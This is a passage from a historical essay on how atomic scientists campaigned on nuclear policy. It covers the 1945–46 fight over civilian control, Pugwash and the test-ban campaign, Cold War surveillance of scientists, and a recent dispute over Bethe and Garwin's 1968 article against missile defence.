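Atomic Archive and Drueding both give the lower penalty as ten years, but the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946* gives five. Either way, a university physicist could have gone to prison for discussing ordinary research with a colleague.

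Howard Curtis of Oak Ridge also objected that a foreign scientist reading the bill would conclude that the Americans were getting ready to bomb his country. The bill would have made the scientists' wartime silence permanent. In a petition to Congress quoted by the National WWII Museum, the Chicago and Oak Ridge associations said the commission would be "virtually immune from outside criticism", because its own security rules could prevent anyone from disclosing the actions that deserved criticism.

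Their slogan, "military control", was not quite accurate. The bill allowed officers to fill the top posts but did not require it, and the president would appoint the commissioners. Drueding, who mostly sympathises with the campaigners, concedes that the bill was not an open grab for power. The scientists also had an obvious stake, since the bill would have restricted their own research. Szilard and Herbert Anderson, a physicist who had worked at Chicago and Los Alamos, told Congress that it would keep young scientists out of the field. This was a reasonable point, but it also served their profession's interests, so a listener in 1945 had more reason to discount it than to discount the same people's warnings about an arms race.

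### The split between senior and junior scientists

Szilard brought copies of the bill to Chicago around 9 October, and the scientists there met to discuss it that evening. Two days later Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence signed a telegram for publication, saying that the bill resulted from "well-informed and experienced consideration". They wanted a law quickly so that research could resume. Compton, the fourth member of the scientific panel, did not sign.

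The younger scientists had assumed that the panel represented them. Anderson, who was visiting Chicago, wrote to the chairman of the Los Alamos association that his confidence in these leaders was shaken. He guessed that "these worthy men were duped" and had never seen the bill's text. Drueding reports an unsubstantiated rumour that Groves described the bill to the panel orally and left out the possibility of military control. Oppenheimer's testimony to Congress gives Anderson's guess some support. He said he didn't know much about the bill, but that "you could do almost anything" under it and a wise commission could work with almost complete freedom.

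Scientists' reactions depended partly on where they had worked during the war. At Chicago and Oak Ridge, the Army had kept scientists from discussing work beyond their own narrow tasks, and they came out of the war resenting military security. At Los Alamos, Oppenheimer had insisted that cleared scientists could talk freely to one another. Scientists there were more willing to believe him when he said that he was working to improve the bill and that public opposition would do harm.

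Historians disagree about Oppenheimer's part. Kimball Smith describes him as a "quiet, private advisor" to the young men in Washington, who had to be guarded in public because he had been advising the government since May. Drueding emphasises that Oppenheimer telephoned and telegraphed Los Alamos to calm the scientists, and that he criticised their distrust of the military in front of Congress. Both accounts are consistent with Oppenheimer sharing the campaign's aims but disliking its methods. Compton took a similar position. He testified against the bill's security provisions, but complained privately that "some of our scientific boys" had confused matters by going to congressmen. He thought scientists who spoke about policy should make clear they were speaking as citizens.

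The campaigners went ahead anyway, and by 15 October several were working from the Wardman Park Hotel in Washington. TIME's *The Guilty Men* reported that scientists were writing to Congress and speaking out in the press, and that some talked of breaking the Army's security rules to force a showdown. In Britain, similar talk brought a threat of prosecution. TIME's *Crackdown* reported that Churchill, by then leader of the opposition, hoped the law would be used "with utmost vigor" against scientists who threatened to publish what they knew.

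The pressure led May's committee to reopen its hearings for a day on 18 October, and this time critics of the bill testified. By the end of the month, people from every major project laboratory had gathered in Washington to found the Federation of Atomic Scientists. It had a small office, volunteer staff and one secretary. Of the 23 delegates there in November, Kimball Smith counted only six who were 35 or older, and most were about 30.

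The scientists met members of Congress and journalists, who were eager to hear from them. They gave lectures and radio talks, taught physics to politicians and published a book of essays, *One World or None*. The League of Women Voters, the Farm Bureau, the General Federation of Women's Clubs and the Congress of Industrial Organizations joined the campaign for civilian control. In 1946 Albert Einstein became chairman of a separate committee to raise money for the cause.

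Some of the scientists' public warnings rested on physics and engineering, and others on a view of how governments behave. TIME's *In a Locked Room* includes both kinds. Louis Ridenour of MIT gave a technical warning that an enemy might disguise a bomb as a grand piano, and that science had no means of detecting it before it went off. Four Oak Ridge scientists compared the arms race between governments to two men in a locked room, each pointing a loaded machine gun at the other, where it makes no difference that one gun is a later model.

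### What the Atomic Energy Act gave and kept

Truman stopped supporting the May-Johnson bill, and in December Senator Brien McMahon introduced a replacement. McMahon chaired a special Senate committee that had spent much of November and December learning about nuclear physics, with the physicist Edward Condon as its adviser. McMahon's first draft largely followed the views of the project scientists, according to The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. Groves opposed it because he considered it weak on security.

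The scientists probably deserve much, but not all, of the credit for this change. Senator Arthur Vandenberg had already held up the May-Johnson bill with a procedural manoeuvre. The State Department had objected that it might interfere with international talks, and Truman's adviser John Snyder had sent him a list of its faults. A legal scholar quoted by the National WWII Museum judged in 1948 that the scientists had become "a major political factor" in the legislation.

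In February 1946, news broke that a Soviet defector in Canada had exposed a spy ring. Groves told senators that a British physicist on the project had passed information to Soviet agents. Congress then tightened the bill, changing its section on the "dissemination" of information to one on the "control" of information. Senators also added a committee through which the armed forces would advise on military matters. The House passed the bill by 265 votes to 79, and Truman signed it on 1 August 1946.

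The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (US Congress, 1946), usually called the McMahon Act, met the scientists' main institutional demand by putting atomic energy, including weapons production, under the control of five full-time civilian commissioners from 1 January 1947. But it also created a category called restricted data, which covered all information about designing and making nuclear weapons, whatever its source. Even an idea that a physicist worked out alone at a university could be secret as soon as he or she had it.

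The National WWII Museum seems too generous in counting the loosening of restrictions on scientific information among the scientists' successes. The final act was looser than wartime practice, and the new commission supported a good deal of civilian research. But Congress kept strict secrecy about the bomb, the subject on which the scientists most needed to inform the public, and civilians would now decide what scientists could say about it.

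### The *Bulletin* and the failure of international control

The *Bulletin* began during this campaign and argued for civilian control and an international agreement. According to a speaker recorded by the Nuclear Museum, Robert Hutchins, the president of the University of Chicago, gave $1,000 of his own money and $9,000 of the university's for a conference on the bomb and for the new publication. The magazine gave its writers, many of whom already worked at the university, a place to publish that neither the Army nor a newspaper editor controlled, although secrecy law still applied.

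Kimball Smith's history sums up the campaigners' message in three points: the United States could not keep a monopoly of the bomb, no effective defence against it existed, and a nuclear arms race would probably destroy civilisation. They concluded that some international body had to control atomic energy, and for a while the government agreed. In March 1946 it published the *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report. The report proposed an international agency that would take over only the dangerous activities and leave other research to countries and private bodies. Oppenheimer sat on the five-man board that worked out the plan, along with one executive each from New Jersey Bell, Monsanto and General Electric.

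The government took a plan that the scientists broadly liked to the United Nations, but Bohr wrote in 1950 that the talks had still not produced an agreement. The campaign's methods had suited a fight in Congress, where voters and newspapers could put pressure on members, but they gave the scientists no influence over Stalin, who had made his own bomb project a top priority after Hiroshima. The scientists also couldn't do much about the distrust between the American and Soviet governments, which the spy cases made worse.

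Their influence at home also declined quickly. Von Hippel attributes this to fading public interest and the scientists' return to research and teaching. Loyalty investigations later made political activity more dangerous for those who continued.

### Why people listened

The campaigners' first claim to a hearing was their inside knowledge, which served them well on the points closest to physics. Many politicians believed the country had a secret it could keep. The scientists said the only real secret had been whether a bomb would work, and that Hiroshima had revealed it. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, a little over four years after the Franck committee had said that other countries might have one within ten years. Judged by track record, the forecast was good, but that doesn't show the committee was right about the remedy. Stalin had started his programme in 1943,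 and he might have built the bomb just as fast if the Americans had demonstrated theirs in a desert.

The scientists got a hearing because they were famous. One article quoted by the National WWII Museum called them "awesome creatures" and "men almost from a different planet, politically speaking". Most of the people in the Washington office were unknown outside their own field, so their fame came largely from having worked on the bomb. Much of their audience listened because of the atomic attack on Japan, which some of their colleagues had tried to prevent. Few had suffered serious consequences for speaking out by then, and none had quit the project in protest, as Joseph Rotblat had in 1944.

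The scientists could also work elsewhere, since physicists were in demand and the Army was not the only possible employer. The best evidence concerns Oppenheimer, who according to Kimball Smith had ten or twelve tempting job offers after the war, including ones from Columbia and Harvard. It is harder to say how secure a 30-year-old from Oak Ridge felt. But outside offers do not seem to have been enough to make people speak freely, because Oppenheimer publicly endorsed the May-Johnson bill despite having so many. He could easily have replaced his salary, but his position as a government adviser would have been much harder to replace, and the young scientists in the Washington office had no such position to lose.

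## Pugwash and the campaign against nuclear testing

Public interest in the atomic scientists' warnings had faded by 1950, but the hydrogen bomb revived it. In March 1954 the United States tested a bomb called Bravo in the Pacific. Its designers expected a yield of 8 megatons and got 15, about a thousand times that of the Hiroshima bomb, according to Burr and Montford's *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (2003). Fallout, the radioactive debris from the explosion, landed on a Japanese fishing boat and made the whole crew ill, and one man died. Over the following years some scientists campaigned openly against testing, while others raised their concerns privately with Soviet colleagues. Governments eventually signed treaties that both groups had wanted, but it is hard to show that the scientists were the reason.

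### Rotblat leaves Los Alamos

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist working in England, followed his mentor James Chadwick to Los Alamos in 1944. He thought the Allies needed a bomb to deter Hitler from using one. The biography *Joseph Rotblat* quotes him as saying he left because he learned towards the end of that year that the Germans had long since abandoned their project, so he could no longer justify being there. He also recalled General Groves saying over dinner that the purpose of the Allied project was now to subdue the Soviet Union.

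American officials nearly blocked Rotblat's departure and told him not to discuss his reasons, according to a summary of an interview with him in the online archive Digital Commonwealth. *Rotblat* (2009), a post on a Pugwash history blog, quotes his description of the thick security file that accused him of being a spy.

Rotblat's resignation did not serve as a warning at the time, because he followed instructions to keep his reasons from his colleagues. It probably helped his credibility later, since it showed he would give up important work on principle. In England he moved into medical physics, and in 1954 he began to study the fallout from weapons tests. His calculations showed that the United States had greatly understated the radioactivity, according to the Arms Control Association, and the press covered them widely.

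### Eaton's money

In July 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell released a statement that Einstein had signed shortly before his death. The Russell-Einstein Manifesto warned that nuclear war might end the human race and called on scientists to meet and discuss the danger. Russell's group planned a conference in India, but the Suez crisis of 1956 prevented it. Cyrus Eaton, a Canadian-born steel and railway magnate, then offered to pay for a meeting. McMaster University's *The Pugwash Conference* records his one condition, that it take place in his birthplace, Pugwash.

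The usual count of 22 participants at the July 1957 meeting leaves out a twenty-third, the left-leaning physicist Eric Burhop, because Rotblat and Russell wanted the group to seem more centrist. The 22 are described as scientists, but one was a law professor.

Eaton paid the full cost of the first three conferences and helped fund two more. He also had strong political opinions. He compared the FBI to the Gestapo on American television, and in September 1959 he pressed the organisers to endorse a disarmament plan that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had just announced. Eugene Rabinowitch, the editor of the *Bulletin*, refused. He thought scientists from both sides would keep coming only if Pugwash didn't back either government.

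Eaton's money does not seem to have changed what Pugwash said, but it did affect what Americans thought of Pugwash. The Ford Foundation turned down a request for funds, partly because of Eaton's statements. In September 1960 the American organisers told the newspapers that Eaton would attend future conferences only as a guest, and they described the conferences as independent and nonpartisan. They had good reasons to break with him, including their need for other donors. The break didn't satisfy their critics. The next year a Senate subcommittee issued a hostile report on Pugwash that devoted twelve pages to Eaton.

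### Scientists who were close to their governments

Pugwash participants met in private and came as individuals rather than as representatives of their countries. In practice, the Soviet and Chinese authorities decided who could go. The historian John Krige, reviewing recent research in *Article Review Forum No. 852* (Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues, 2019), disputes that the Western members were different. Krige argues that Jerome Wiesner, who became President Kennedy's science adviser, didn't need instructions from Washington because people there could rely on him to present their views. In the early 1960s, the State Department also forbade some American scientists who advised the government on arms control to hold separate talks with Soviet colleagues through Pugwash.

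The Soviet members worked for the state, which watched what they did at the conferences, so they were poor sources of independent opinion on Soviet policy. But their ties to the government also made them worth talking to. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista points out in *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War* (2023) that Soviet leaders respected scientists and gave them privileged access, whereas American scientists had to compete with other groups for their government's attention. Mikhail Millionshchikov, who chaired the Soviet Pugwash committee, thought the meetings were important because people who knew the problems could inform their governments unofficially.

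Getting an argument to people in power therefore depends more on access than on independence. Belfield's case for AI researchers as campaigners rests partly on the same kind of access. But private persuasion does little to inform the public. Few people had heard of Pugwash before its 1995 Nobel Prize, partly because its members had avoided publicity.

### The talks on missile defence

The best-documented example of this kind of persuasion concerns anti-ballistic missiles, which are meant to shoot down incoming nuclear missiles. By the early 1960s a number of American scientists had concluded that such defences would make both countries less safe. A country's cheapest response to a good defence would be to build more warheads to overwhelm it. Defences would also work better against a weakened enemy, so in a crisis each side would have a reason to strike first and rely on its defences against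 retaliation.

American scientists put this argument to Soviet colleagues at Pugwash and then in a smaller group, the Soviet-American Disarmament Study. The Ford Foundation, which had refused to fund Pugwash, paid for the American side. The group first met off the record in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in June 1964, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *RG XXI-B*. Many participants were close to their governments. The National Security Archive has published a list of those at one later meeting, which describes Henry Kissinger as a Harvard professor and White House consultant, and Millionshchikov as a former deputy director of the Kurchatov Institute, a Soviet nuclear research centre.

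In 1972 the two governments signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited each to two defensive sites. In *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile*, Rani examines the claim that the scientists helped bring about the treaty, mostly using evidence Evangelista collected. There is strong evidence that they changed the minds of some Soviet colleagues. In January 1964 the head of the Soviet Pugwash delegation was deeply sceptical of the American argument, but later that year he was more sympathetic. Two Americans who knew him before and after this change credited it to the informal meetings in between.

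There is much less evidence that Soviet scientists then persuaded their leaders. They had opportunities to do so, but Evangelista found hardly any record of direct appeals. This may be because the Soviet government was so secretive. Soviet leaders may also have concluded that missile defence wouldn't work, in which case they would lose little by giving it up and would get an agreement they wanted anyway. Rani considers this about as likely as the explanation that the scientists' argument was crucial, so it seems too confident of Rani to call the treaty a "big win" for unofficial diplomacy.

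The timing is also a problem for the scientists' case. When American officials proposed limits on defences to Premier Alexei Kosygin in 1967, the idea baffled him. The Foreign Service Journal (2020) suggests that the Soviet political leadership had never heard the argument in any detail. If so, the scientists' talks had not conveyed it to the leadership after three years. The leaders accepted the argument by 1972, but by then they had also heard it from American negotiators.

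President Nixon and Kissinger first proposed a limited American missile defence in 1969. The National Security Archive's *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972* notes that Kissinger did not initially intend the treaty's sharp restrictions, although he had attended the study group's talks. American critics of missile defence had been making their case in public, as Garwin and Bethe did in a 1968 article.

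In 1972 Millionshchikov credited Pugwash proposals with contributing to six agreements, including this treaty and the 1963 test ban. But he was writing to justify continued government support for Pugwash, so his list is weak evidence. Kubbig (1998), using sources that scholars had not yet studied systematically, found that Pugwash was historically important as a place to talk but had clear limits. The scientists probably made an agreement on missile defence easier to reach, but it is hard to claim much more on the evidence so far.

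### Fallout and Pauling's petition

The campaign against testing was much more public. Its main opponent inside the American government was the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian body the atomic scientists had fought for in 1946. The commission was responsible for the tests and also told the public they were safe. Its own studies had raised questions about strontium-90, a radioactive substance in fallout that was getting into food. In 2001 a government study tentatively estimated that fallout from the 1950s tests might have caused more than 11,000 deaths in the United States.

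In 1957 the chemist Linus Pauling, who had a university post and a Nobel Prize, started a scientists' appeal for a complete ban on nuclear testing. About 2,000 American scientists signed within two weeks, and the total eventually reached about 11,000 from many countries. Senators later questioned Pauling about how he had gathered the signatures. The petition showed that a great many scientists wanted testing to stop, but most of them had probably not studied fallout, so the number of signatures was weaker evidence of how dangerous it was. Pauling was still campaigning in April 1962, when he picketed the White House and protested again the next day before going inside for Kennedy's dinner for Nobel laureates, as the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Out of the Nuclear Shadow* (2015) recounts.

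### The baby teeth of St. Louis

Fallout drifted far beyond the test sites, so scientists without security clearances could measure it. In St. Louis, a citizens' group of scientists and physicians asked parents to send in their children's baby teeth. The body treats strontium-90 from fallout much like calcium and builds it into growing teeth. The strontium stays in the crown once it has formed, so a tooth that falls out at six or seven records what mother and baby consumed years earlier.

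The physician Louise Reiss organised volunteers who catalogued tens of thousands of teeth a year. The US Public Health Service gave grants for a laboratory at Washington University, which began work in 1961, according to the Missouri Encyclopedia. The staff pooled teeth by type and by year of birth and measured the strontium-90 in them. Rosenthal, in *Implications of Environmental Strontium 90 Accumulation in Teeth and Bone of Children*, found that a simple equation fitted the results for bottle-fed children:

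*strontium-90 in the tooth = K × strontium-90 in cow's milk*

Both amounts are per gram of calcium, and *K* was 0.63 for baby incisors and 0.77 for second molars. The level in incisors rose from almost nothing in children born before 1950 to a peak of 10.6 picocuries, a unit of radioactivity, in those born around the end of 1963. The survey therefore showed that fallout was reaching children through their food, but not whether the amounts were harmful. Rosenthal still considered that question open years later.

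The survey's most famous result is that children born in 1963 had 50 times as much strontium-90 in their teeth as those born in 1950. This finding can't have led to the 1963 test ban, although the UNC Gillings School of Global Public Health's *Cold War cache of 100,000 baby teeth provides unique opportunity* credits it with doing so, because children born in 1963 didn't begin to lose their teeth until about 1969. Eric Reiss, a physician at Washington University, presented results from the survey to the Senate in support of the treaty, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Incisors in the heartland*, but these must have come from older children. Rosenthal's figures suggest that the results available by then showed an average of 0.45 picocuries for children born in 1952 to 1954 and 2.79 for those born in 1957, about six times as much.

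The organisers were worried about testing from the start, so a sceptic could have suspected them of bias. But other laboratories could collect teeth and check the results, and German researchers found similar levels in children born in the early 1950s.

### The weapons laboratories

The best-known scientist on the other side was Edward Teller, a physicist who had worked on the hydrogen bomb. He helped found the Livermore laboratory in California, which designed nuclear weapons, and became its director in 1958. In June 1957 he and Ernest Lawrence told President Eisenhower that further tests would allow them to make "clean" bombs with little fallout. During the meeting Eisenhower suggested giving the technology to the Soviets. Brotherhood of the Bomb's *Notes for Chapter Nineteen* records that Teller, once outside the Oval Office, asked an aide to tell the president this was not a good idea.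 Two days after the meeting, Eisenhower spoke hopefully to reporters about an absolutely clean bomb.

Teller also argued that the Soviet Union could cheat on a ban by muffling its underground explosions. In September 1958 he told officials that Livermore was especially interested in small nuclear weapons, and he suggested that a treaty might allow underground tests below a certain size, an exemption that would cover his own laboratory's work. Listeners had good reason to take into account that Teller and his Livermore colleagues worked for an institution that needed tests to do its job.

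Teller was partly right that tests could be concealed. A 1958 government panel led by Bethe thought inspectors and monitoring stations could enforce a ban, but it admitted that underground tests were difficult to detect. Carson Mark, who worked at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, disputed Teller's claims about concealment.

*Scientists, Politics, and the Bomb*, written in the early 1960s for Air & Space Forces Magazine, used Bethe and Teller as its main example of honest scientific opinion that rested on political judgement. This was partly fair. Physics could help determine whether a muffled explosion would escape detection, but not how much risk of cheating the United States should accept.

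Secrecy made even the technical questions harder to settle. In late 1958 an Air Force office concluded from new data that many more earthquakes would look like underground tests than experts had thought. The office had greatly overestimated the number of small earthquakes in the Soviet Union. Soviet scientists challenged the figures and some Air Force scientists doubted them, but the work was so highly classified that it took several years to find the mistake. Meanwhile, the error strengthened the case against a test ban.

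### Why the 1963 treaty happened

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in late 1958, started again in 1961 and signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty on 5 August 1963. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but underground tests remained legal because the governments couldn't agree on inspections. Khrushchev had dismissed the Western scientists who wanted inspections as government employees trying to get spies into his country. But he also had a motive for opposing inspections, since he later wrote that inspectors would have discovered how weak the Soviet Union was.

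The historian Lawrence Wittner gives most of the credit to public opposition to testing. In *Looking Back*, he concentrates on Norman Cousins, a magazine editor who co-founded the antinuclear group SANE. Cousins carried messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev and persuaded Kennedy to give the conciliatory speech that restarted the talks. In an article for the History News Network, Wittner also argues that antinuclear protest led Kennedy to wait eight months before resuming atmospheric tests.

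Burr and Montford's documents show other motives. Kennedy wanted to stop nuclear weapons from spreading, above all to China, and the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 made both governments more eager for an agreement. Evangelista gives more weight to scientists' contacts across the Cold War divide. Reviewing his book *Unarmed Forces*, Abrams (2001) finds the case strong. But Evangelista also lists the cost of the arms race and the fear of war among the reasons for Soviet restraint.

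These explanations are compatible. The Cuban crisis helps explain why the treaty came in 1963, but not why the three governments had already stopped testing in 1958. Fear of fallout better explains the 1958 pause, and it fits a treaty that banned the kinds of tests that spread the most fallout. The aim of stopping the spread of nuclear weapons fits the treaty less well, because a new nuclear power could still test underground, and some of Kennedy's advisers doubted that the treaty would prevent proliferation.

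If fear of fallout mattered as much as this suggests, scientists outside government probably mattered too. Rotblat, Pauling and the St. Louis group made it harder for officials to tell the public that the fear was groundless, although the sick fishermen would have frightened people anyway. The scientists had much less success against the arms race. Testing moved underground, and public pressure to end testing declined once fallout was no longer a major worry, as Wittner observes in Foreign Policy In Focus' *From the Partial Test Ban Treaty to a Nuclear Weapons-Free World*.

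## What the archives show about the atomic scientists' independence

University posts made many of the atomic scientists look independent of the government they criticised, but FBI files and the private papers of government advisers, which historians saw only much later, show how much the government could do to a physicist who displeased it. These records have also led to an argument about whether two of the most admired critics of missile defence were working for weapons makers at the same time.

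### What the government could take away

In *Edward Condon and the Cold War Politics of Loyalty*, the historian Jessica Wang (2001) describes how controls that began with secret work spread to the rest of the profession. A scientist on a classified project who lost a security clearance could not continue the research. From 1947, every federal employee had to pass a loyalty check to keep their job, whether or not they handled secrets. By the early 1950s many universities were firing or blacklisting academics who refused to cooperate with anticommunist investigators. Scientists who openly challenged Cold War policy also risked losing the right to travel or grants for unclassified research. A university post therefore gave only limited protection.

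The Federation of American Scientists attracted official attention early. The House Committee on Un-American Activities, which looked for communists in public life, began investigating the scientists' movement at Oak Ridge in June 1946, as the House was starting to debate the McMahon bill. The FBI collected a stack of folders on the Federation. Wang and other researchers later obtained them through freedom of information requests, and the Federation's *The Early FAS and the FBI* describes their contents. Informants reported on meetings and who attended. The San Francisco branch of the Office of Naval Research sent a Navy scientist, apparently against his will, to join the local chapter and report back. The Office of Naval Research was also a major source of grants for university physics.

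Willard Libby, a chemist on the Atomic Energy Commission, noticed that the Federation's newsletter opposed the government on several points. He asked whether the Attorney General had considered adding the group to the official list of subversive organisations. The FBI had investigated the Federation and found no sign of communist control.

Members at the time had more reason to worry, because officials were refusing clearances to scientists without giving reasons. The Federation sent out a questionnaire to find out how common this was and how much classified work scientists did. Many officials thought that asking about classified work broke the security laws.

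### Condon, Oppenheimer and Pauling

Edward Condon, the physicist who had advised McMahon's committee, had to defend himself for years, although nobody ever showed that he had done anything wrong. He spent six weeks as Oppenheimer's deputy at Los Alamos in 1943 and resigned after clashing with General Groves, partly over security. From 1945 he directed the National Bureau of Standards, a federal laboratory.

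In March 1948 J. Parnell Thomas, who chaired the House committee and had fought civilian control of atomic energy, called Condon "one of the weakest links in our atomic security". As evidence, the committee quoted an FBI letter saying that Condon had been in contact with an alleged spy, but left out the next sentence, which said there was no evidence that these contacts had anything to do with spying.

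Condon withstood the charges at first. The American Physical Society and the National Academy of Sciences backed him, about 150 scientists endorsed a dinner in his honour, and President Truman defended him publicly. The Atomic Energy Commission cleared him and said it had no doubts about his loyalty. But the charges came back in 1951, and Condon left the government for a well-paid job at Corning Glass Works.

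In 1954 Condon applied for a security clearance to work on a Navy project at Corning, and he got it in June. The Secretary of the Navy revoked it in October, after a newspaper reported it, and Vice President Nixon took the credit while campaigning. By then four boards had cleared Condon, and he decided not to go through another review. New York University offered him the chair of its physics department, then withdrew the offer amid rumours that hiring him would cost it federal money. In 1956 he found a permanent academic post at Washington University in St. Louis, where Arthur Compton had a record of hiring people in political trouble.

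Condon was never out of work for long, and Wang thinks the lasting damage was to his spirits. For a few years a private company even gave him some protection from the government. But he had unusually powerful friends, and a junior physicist watching his case could not have expected a president's help.

Oppenheimer had more influence to lose, because he had been the government's leading technical adviser on nuclear weapons. He recommended against developing the hydrogen bomb. In 1954, after a long hearing about his loyalty, associations and advice, the Atomic Energy Commission took away his clearance. Kirkus Reviews' *The Great Weapons Heresy* summarises one book's argument that the real cause was his opposition to the military's strategy of massive retaliation, the threat to answer aggression with an all-out nuclear attack. This is plausible, since the government had known about his communist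 friends when it chose him to run Los Alamos. He never regained his clearance, according to Physics World's *Atomic secrets and the red scare*, but the Department of Energy voided the decision in 2022.

The decision ended Oppenheimer's access to secrets and to the officials who had relied on him, but he kept his post as director of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, and with it his income. Other advisers could see that unwelcome advice might later count against them, even if they gave it in private.

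Linus Pauling had less to fear from a clearance board, because he could argue about fallout without seeing secret documents. But von Hippel recounts that the Senate Internal Security Subcommittee summoned him in 1960 and asked him whether communists had helped with his petition against nuclear testing. Pauling refused to name the people who had collected signatures, and he went on campaigning.

### The Federation's retreat

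Von Hippel dates the Federation's decline to the period after 1950, when Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British group at Los Alamos, confessed to giving the Soviet Union the design of the Nagasaki bomb. The FBI then put scientists who favoured arms control under much closer surveillance. The Federation did not recover until 1970, when the mathematician Jeremy Stone took charge. Surveillance was probably only part of the reason for the decline, since the campaign had been losing strength before Fuchs confessed.

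In her 1999 book, *American Science in an Age of Anxiety*, which Physics World reviewed, Wang holds the scientists partly responsible. In 1946 they had won by organising public support. Under pressure from anticommunists, they turned to private negotiations with officials for limited goals. This seemed to help at first, but over time they gave up most of their influence on security policy. Most scientists also answered accusations by insisting that they were loyal, and so tacitly accepted the government's right to question their loyalty.

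### Who paid for physics

The government was also the physicists' main source of research money. In 1949 the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission supplied 96% of federal spending on physical science research at universities, according to the historian Daniel Kevles in *The Physicists*. The commission was a civilian body, but it mainly made bombs. A professor paid by a university could still depend on the weapons budget for equipment and assistants' wages.

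The historian Paul Forman argued in a 1987 article, "Behind Quantum Electronics", that this money changed physics itself. He thought the military had gained more from the arrangement than the physicists, many of whom believed they had persuaded it to pay for research they would have done anyway. In his view, physicists turned towards techniques and devices that the armed forces could use, while continuing to describe their work as fundamental. Forman had earlier made a similar argument about Germany after the First World War. According to Schweber, a historian of physics and biographer of Bethe, Forman claimed that some German physicists rejected or limited strict causality to adapt to a culture hostile to it.

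The historian Benjamin Wilson's doctoral thesis, *Insiders and outsiders* (2014), gives an example that fits Forman's account. In the 1960s, government consultants secretly studied whether lasers could destroy ballistic missiles. Through this work they founded nonlinear optics, the study of how very intense light behaves in materials. The military's question led to real physics, but physicists without military money might have chosen a different question.

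Kevles objected to Forman that physics has no natural course from which a funder could divert it, since somebody always pays and has interests. This seems right as far as it goes, but it is compatible with the narrower claim that researchers in a field with one dominant funder will learn more about what that funder wants to know. Meredith Whittaker has since drawn a parallel with corporate money in AI research.

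It is harder to tell whether the money affected what physicists said in public. If it did, it probably made them quieter rather than dishonest, and historians have trouble finding evidence of what people chose not to say. There is some evidence that funders considered politics. In 1969 scientists learned that the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare had regularly kept people off its advisory panels for taking part in civil rights demonstrations or antiwar protests.

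### The 1968 article on missile defence

Missile defence had divided the armed forces from the beginning. According to *Advice and Dissent*, two months after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, the press reported that the Army wanted to spend $6.7 billion upgrading its antiaircraft missile into a missile defence. The next day it reported on a paper in which the Air Force doubted that the Army's system would work. Within days the Air Force announced its own system. Meanwhile, President Eisenhower was turning for advice to scientists outside the government, who eventually formed the President's Science Advisory Committee.

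In 1967 President Johnson decided to deploy an anti-missile system called Sentinel. His science advisers had told him that an enemy could easily get around it and that the Soviet Union would respond by building more missiles. But Nixon, then a rival for the presidency, was claiming that the Soviets were ahead in missile defence.

Richard Garwin and Hans Bethe, who both advised the government, published their case against the system in *Scientific American* in March 1968. They described how a country able to build intercontinental missiles could also defeat the defences against them. An interceptor that works above the atmosphere has to pick out the real warhead from everything travelling with it. Light decoys follow the same path as a heavy warhead there because no air slows them. The attacker can also confuse or blind the radars that guide the interceptors. These countermeasures are much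 easier to build than a defence that can cope with all of them.

Von Hippel treats the article as a success of public-interest science, but he gives much of the credit to suburban residents. Sentinel's long-range interceptors carried nuclear warheads 300 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, and the Defense Department planned to base them near Boston, Chicago, Seattle and other large cities. People who lived near the sites protested, and members of Congress became interested. The article then gave those members technical arguments they could follow.

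The Nixon administration moved the interceptors away from the cities and renamed the system Safeguard. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee held hearings anyway and invited the scientists who opposed the system. The administration got money for the first two sites only because Vice President Spiro Agnew broke a tie in the Senate. The critics lost, but von Hippel thinks Nixon's officials decided because of the vote to use Safeguard as a bargaining chip in the talks that led to the 1972 treaty.

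Bethe did not use every argument that would have helped his side. Many residents feared that a Sentinel warhead might explode by accident, and David Inglis, a physicist at Argonne National Laboratory, thought the danger deserved serious consideration. Bethe said that the system's safety did not worry him, according to Time's *The ABM*. This makes his criticisms of the system somewhat more credible.

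### Wilson's case against the authors

Wilson tells a very different story about the same article in his book *Strange Stability* and again in a January 2026 *Bulletin* piece, "How Hans Bethe and Richard Garwin served the missile defense system they publicly criticized".

In the Harvard Gazette interview *Cold War arms-control pioneers perhaps weren’t peacemakers we thought they were*, Wilson argues that the scientists who created the field of arms control represented powerful institutions, including very successful weapons contractors, and that those institutions' interests influenced their arguments. The scientists said they were restraining the arms race. "What they always argued for was more research and development," Wilson says. An adviser could oppose building a weapon and still support further research on it, which kept the laboratories and contractors in business. Disarmament would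 have put them out of work, and the same advisers dismissed it as utopian. Wilson thinks some of the scientists served these interests without realising it.

The 1968 article is his most striking example. According to Matias's review, *Strange Stability*, Bethe and Garwin first sent *Scientific American* a draft that supported the weapon, and the magazine's editors steered them into opposing it. By the same account, both men had contracts with weapons makers at the time.

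The *Bulletin* published four replies, which it lists with Wilson's article on its topic page, *Hans Bethe*. One is by von Hippel, who had worked with both men, and another by Garwin's son Tom, who called the article a "vilification". The most detailed criticism of Wilson's evidence comes from the historian Barton Bernstein. Bernstein (2026), in *Responsibility in scholarship*, goes through the documents one at a time:

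- In 1960 the President's Science Advisory Committee wrote that there "may be" valid arguments on a point about an early missile defence called Nike-Zeus. Wilson reported the committee as saying that there were valid arguments.
- Wilson says that Bethe recommended $335 million for missile defence in 1960. Bernstein finds Bethe's letter ambiguous and thinks he may have been endorsing a cut of $63 million.
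- In 1965 an advisory panel supported further design and research. Wilson quotes this but leaves out a warning near the start of its report that deployment might be to the country's "long-term net disadvantage". Bernstein suspects that the panel was divided and had settled on a compromise.
- In July 1969 Garwin wrote to every senator to oppose Safeguard. In the letter he said openly that he had contributed to the ideas behind the system.

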